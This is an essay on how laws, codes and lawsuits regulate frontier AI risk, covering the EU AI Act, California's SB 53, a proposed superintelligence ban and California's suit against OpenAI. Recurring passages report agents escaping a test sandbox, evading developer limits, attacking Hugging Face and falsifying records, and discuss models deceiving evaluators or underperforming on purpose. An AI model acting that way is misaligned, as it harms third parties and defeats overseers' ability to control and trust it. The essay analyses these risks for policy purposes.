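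A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its developer. But then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for such behaviour. This incentive would be particularly bad because the public relies on developers to find these problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the firm. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced, general-purpose AI, which is roughly five to ten American companies by their estimate. They compare these companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its safe products can become risky overnight if it mismanages its other business. They can approve drugs one at a time, since what a drugmaker does after selling a drug rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

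An AI developer can create hazards that no rule about a single model would cover. A thief might steal a secret training method before the developer has used it, or an employee might sabotage the company's internal safeguards. Two models that are fairly safe on their own could be dangerous together if one is a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a strong example of why the whole firm matters, because most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and rules for products on sale would not have applied to them.

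The proposal covers whom to regulate but leaves open what the companies would have to do. Requirements could range from disclosing their safety tests and any dangerous abilities they find, to undergoing inspections as close as those at nuclear power stations. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

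A more serious worry is that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller firms. Caputo (2025) notes that tracking computing resources lets governments find the important developers only while progress depends on ever larger training runs. A spending threshold has much the same weakness, because a cheaper method could let a company spending far less build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that firm-level regulation would then be insufficient, but think it would still be necessary for the most advanced systems. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Restrictions on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient.

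The proposal still needs a definition of AI, because someone has to decide which spending counts towards the $1 billion. But the definition would matter much less than in the landlord's case, since a company that spends several billion dollars a year training general-purpose models is covered under any sensible definition.

Another criticism is that developers are the wrong people to put in charge of reducing harm. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, policymakers should start with a harm and work back through everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which the new defences did not fix, had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, making a model safer may do little for the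 victims of fake sexual images if websites are slow to remove the images.

The essay is persuasive about amplified risks like this one, where websites, police and schools can all help. It is less persuasive about a goal a model learned in training, since only someone with the weights can retrain the model. Its warning that companies lack independence applies to both kinds of risk. Developers have reasons to interpret safety rules in their own favor, so outsiders need enough access to check their work.

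The US executive branch is considering another form of firm-level oversight, according to an article in Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of an industry body, and those rules would have the force of law. A government supervisor and the courts would oversee the body. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development. The article recommends designing the body's governance carefully, which is sensible but leaves most of the difficulty to the people who draft its charter.

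### AI exceptionalism and ordinary duties

Any special regime for AI might also give companies an excuse to avoid ordinary legal duties. Luccioni and LaCroix use "AI exceptionalism" for the idea that AI is so new that it needs exceptional rules, and they argue that companies benefit from this idea. People who think of a system as an unpredictable being may excuse its maker from duties that every other company has. Negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright law apply, or should apply, to AI companies.

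Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. They say that talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as strange behaviour by its software, when people should have been asking about corporate responsibility and product safety. This argument has some merit, since calling software autonomous shouldn't excuse the company behind it, just as a chemical company can't disclaim responsibility when its waste poisons a river.

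However, describing a behaviour as learned doesn't necessarily excuse the company. Negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm. The agents' message boards went back to at least May, so a court could ask whether OpenAI should have seen the danger before July. Evidence about what the agents had learned could strengthen an ordinary negligence claim. The label "AI" has not stopped California from suing OpenAI, although a lawsuit does not establish liability.

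Luccioni and LaCroix accept that AI may raise unprecedented legal questions, and they want new laws aimed at particular problems. They also recommend copying the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments signed it while the science was still developing and had expert panels review it regularly, so they could amend it as they learned more. Easterbrook's fear of locking today's mistakes into law is a good reason to do the same for AI.

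The best reply to their criticism is that some of the necessary duties don't exist yet. No US law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, a campaign group. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but courts usually apply it only after someone has been hurt. A developer that never checks whether its model behaves differently in tests than in use may owe nobody compensation until the model causes damage.

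Lawmakers can add new duties without replacing the old ones. A law that requires developers to look for hidden goals could also state that passing the required tests is no defence against a negligence claim. A company hacked by an AI agent could then still sue the developer, just as it could sue a contractor who left its doors unlocked.

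## How current AI laws and codes draw the line

The definitions in AI laws partly separate AI-specific risks from familiar ones, though few legislators set out to do this. Of two laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act relies largely on the words "specific to", and California's law on the most advanced models relies largely on whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster. A bill in the US Congress would ban systems based on their capabilities, and a lawsuit in San Francisco relies on legal duties that long predate AI.

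### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

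The Act's definition of systemic risk separates the most advanced models from weaker ones, rather than AI from other technology. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is therefore one that weaker models don't pose, even if a laboratory or a company poses it without AI. Expert help with a biological weapon can qualify, although AI only amplifies that risk. Fraud with a cloned voice probably doesn't, because small models can clone voices too. IBM's risk atlas similarly compares generative AI with older AI.

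When the baseline moves with the technology, a danger can grow and yet, on a literal reading, stop being specific to high-impact capabilities. This would happen if only the best models could find serious flaws in banking software this year, but small, free models could do it next year.

Regulators can act without settling these questions. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under *Recital 111*, the threshold should change as hardware and algorithms improve, and regulators should supplement it with tests of what models can do. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove that the model is safe enough to exempt. Grotto and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on sceptics of the old rules, who would have to show that an AI risk was new.

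Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. That description is fair, since the definition includes harm to "society as a whole". Some flexibility is useful when nobody can list the dangers in advance, but developers also need to know what to test for.

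### Four risks in the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The classes in the table are the author's.

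| Risk named in the Code | What it covers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful | Amplified |
| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated attacks easier or more harmful | Amplified |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting what large populations or powerful people believe or do | Amplified |
| Loss of control | People no longer able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | AI-specific |

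The description of loss of control would also fit the Morris worm, which spread in 1988 faster than people could remove it. But the worm would not fit the mechanism, because the Code lists misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources of the risk, and a worm has none of these.

The Code also deals with test recognition by requiring signatories to reduce the chance that a model deceives them during an evaluation, for example by doing badly on purpose. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. The duty would make no sense for tablets or cars, and is one of the few provisions in any current instrument that depend entirely on a property of learned systems.

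The Act itself still has a serious gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to consider a model's risks during development, but a European regulator might have struggled to show that the rules covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

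### Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses

The AI Act separately lists high-risk uses, including choosing job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. Most of the harms from these uses existed before AI, so the risks on this list are largely existing ones that AI amplifies.

Some of the duties, however, are specific to AI. The developer of a hiring system must check its training data for bias and protect the system against data poisoning. This is reasonable because a risk can need a new remedy even when the harm is familiar.

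A weakness of the EU AI Act is that its high-risk duties don't apply to a program if people wrote all of its rules, because the Act doesn't treat such a program as AI. A bank that scores borrowers with a formula its own staff devised therefore avoids those duties.

Europe's older data protection law partly fills the gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Schufa, a German credit agency, was making automated decisions about people when lenders relied heavily on its scores. The rules on such decisions apply however the agency calculates the score. A borrower who wants to challenge a refusal may therefore get more help from data protection law than from the AI Act.

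Companies have also had to wait for details. According to DLA Piper, the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, but did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until May 2026.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model.

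The statute, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. It must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
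- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers an amplified risk, and the clause on evading control covers an AI-specific one. The clause on crimes can cover either: an amplified risk if a gang orders an agent to steal from a bank and leaves it unsupervised, or an AI-specific risk if the agent decides to steal while doing something else.

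That clause has its own substitution test, with a person in place of the AI system. The test is hard to apply because murder and theft both require a guilty state of mind. If an agent shuts down a hospital's power to free up electricity for its task and patients die, a court would have to decide whether to imagine a person who wanted them to die, one who didn't care, or one who had never thought about them, and only some of these people would be guilty of murder.

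### How the exclusions measure marginal risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions write the concept of marginal risk into law, because they relieve developers of responsibility for harm that would have happened without the model.

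Suppose an attacker who used a frontier model kills 60 people with a chemical weapon. If the model only repeated a passage from a chemistry textbook, the exclusion for public information applies. It doesn't apply if the model worked out from the attacker's notes why several batches had failed, because that advice isn't publicly available. In a cyberattack, a model that only sorted a list of addresses for the attacker's own hacking program would probably fall under the exclusion for immaterial contributions, which concerns harm that a model causes in combination with other software.

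The exemption is harder to apply when every fact in a model's answer is public but nobody has collected them in one place. The statute requires the public version to be "substantially similar" in form, which suggests that a synthesis of 40 obscure papers would not be exempt. A developer could reasonably argue that a synthesis of two well-known papers would be exempt.

Legislators chose a world without foundation models as the baseline for this exclusion, which covers only information available "from a source other than a foundation model". Without these words, each company could point out that its rivals' models already gave the same answer, and no company would be responsible for the combined increase in risk.

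An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that legislators added the exclusion for public information in a later amendment. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" from earlier versions into the definition of catastrophic risk. The merger matters because the final definition depends on a foreseeable disaster, and a capability can exist without hurting anyone.

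Neither exclusion narrows the clause on evading control much. Public information alone can't create the risk that an AI system escapes people's control, so all of that risk is marginal risk added by AI. The same is true of the takeover scenarios that Kapoor and colleagues left out.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was too small

The Hugging Face attack appears to match two of SB 53's three clauses. Agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded the limits OpenAI had set. But nobody died, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. SB 53 therefore describes the right mechanism but applies only when the harm is much greater.

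Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

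According to the Assembly analysis, an amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The change spares companies from reporting every odd result, which helps developers that run millions of tests. It suits familiar risks such as fraud, where investigators have plenty of completed crimes to study, but not learned faults, because every copy of the model has the same fault and a harmless incident may be the only warning. Aviation has a better system. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA.

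### A ban based on precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It is not law, and it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had proposed a broader test, which a system could meet by matching people across a wide range of tasks. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations until a new Department of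 Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell these systems.

The most far-reaching part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company. Reason names two of the six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more. The table compares these five with current systems and with older technology.

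| Precursor trait | Do current systems have it? | Older technology with something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Very probably | Faster chips and programming tools |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, as at Hugging Face | Computer worms |
| "Uplift" in designing weapons of mass destruction | Partly, since trials found more help with planning than with laboratory work | Textbooks, laboratory kits |
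| Deceiving humans | Yes, as when OpenAI's agents falsified records | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| Modifying its own functions | Probably, if editing its own instructions or tools counts | Programs that update themselves |

On research, Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as AI models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. People might argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but Reason points out that "automate" is unqualified.

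Some of the traits are broad enough to include harmless systems. Pluribus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2019, deceived them by bluffing. A ban on systems able to deceive people, read literally, would cover Pluribus. It would also cover a researcher who kept a deceptive model to study it. The definition of the trait needs a condition that separates bluffing at cards from hiding a fault from a developer.

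Reason's main criticism is that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and would outlaw the leading laboratories' current AI. It also objects that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) once without defining it, and that the criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

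The bill's sponsors would accept some of this. Their announcement described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

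The case for banning precursors is that a ban on superintelligence alone might apply too late, since a court order might not stop a system capable of disempowering humanity. Governments similarly control enriched uranium as well as finished nuclear weapons, and Sanders and Casar compare their prison sentences with those for unlawfully developing such weapons. Unlike uranium enrichment, however, a model's capacity to deceive has no agreed measure.

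Including recklessness is easier to defend than Reason suggests. A law that applied only to developers who knew about a dangerous trait would reward them for not testing. Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so a developer might still be liable if it strongly suspected its model could hack other companies and chose not to check.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and under the early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Existing models might therefore remain in use after some correction. Removal is difficult, though, because the skill that lets a model attack a network also lets it find and repair flaws.

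People who want stronger regulation also disagree about the bill. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) supports an AI agency and might accept a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. By November, Casar was suggesting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. A narrower bill would not cover poker programs, but it would still need the definition that the current bill lacks.

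The traits are mostly capabilities, so the bill covers amplified and AI-specific risks together, as the MIT team's category of dangerous capabilities does. The bill could also miss a less capable system with a harmful goal, such as a purchasing agent that has learned to favour whichever supplier raises its score.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, because the company tested the models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (ABC 10 News San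 Diego, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI has said that it has improved safety since the summer, and the court has not decided the case.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. It may not cover this attack, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The agents acted deliberately in some sense, but a prosecutor can't put them on trial.

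Public nuisance avoids this difficulty because it covers a danger or disturbance that someone creates, even if they did not want the result. In California, a nuisance is roughly anything that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. To show that a nuisance is public, the state must prove that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state must also prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant helped to cause it.

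Such claims have failed on causation before. In 2021 a California judge ruled for several opioid manufacturers because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had all made decisions in between. The state has a stronger case on causation against OpenAI because the company's own agents attacked from its own systems. If a stranger had run the agents from downloaded weights, the developer could have made the opioid companies' argument.

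The effect on the public is harder to prove, because a break-in at one company, here Hugging Face, is usually a private wrong. The state will probably have to use the other incidents to show a continuing danger to many people.

Knowledge may be the most contested issue. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it could poison children. They later settled for $305 million. The agents' earlier message boards may have been a warning to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have seen them without knowing that hundreds of agents would attack another company. The outcome may depend on how the court describes the event. In July 2026 it was easy to foresee that agents would get around the limits of a badly isolated test, but not that they would organize an attack on Hugging Face to get around a check that didn't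 exist.

Under California's consumer protection laws, an allegation of deception generally depends on whether a statement was likely to mislead the public. If OpenAI described safeguards it did not have, the state could win on that allegation without proving anything about the agents.

None of these claims requires the state to prove what the agents were pursuing. Bonta rejected the idea that OpenAI could "pass off the blame to machines", and the law supports him insofar as a court can treat a learned agent as a hazard its owner failed to contain, much like a leaking chemical tank. Ordinary law therefore applies to an AI-specific hazard without having to define AI.

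A nuisance claim can address future harm more readily than a negligence claim usually can, because a court can order the defendant to remove the nuisance before it does more damage. If the state won, the court could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. But no statute defines adequate isolation for thousands of agents, so the judge would have to decide what counts. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but it doesn't specify how good the plans must be.

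### Triggers and gaps

The table sets the instruments side by side, with the classes again the author's own judgement.

| Instrument | Trigger | Class of risk reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | A general-purpose model with the most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Amplified and AI-specific | Models that developers keep for research; dangers that small models also pose |
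| Code of Practice | A developer of such a model signs | Three amplified risks and one AI-specific | Voluntary; no reliable way to stop models from recognising tests |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Use of AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit | Mostly amplified | The same harm from a formula that people wrote |
| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and a foreseeable risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Amplified for weapons, AI-specific for evading control | Smaller incidents that reveal the same fault |
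| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence or any one precursor trait | Amplified and AI-specific | No agreed measure of the traits; less capable systems with harmful goals |
| California's lawsuit (undecided) | A foreseeable danger to the public, or misleading claims about safety | Any class | No set standard for safeguards; weak against harm from downloaded models |
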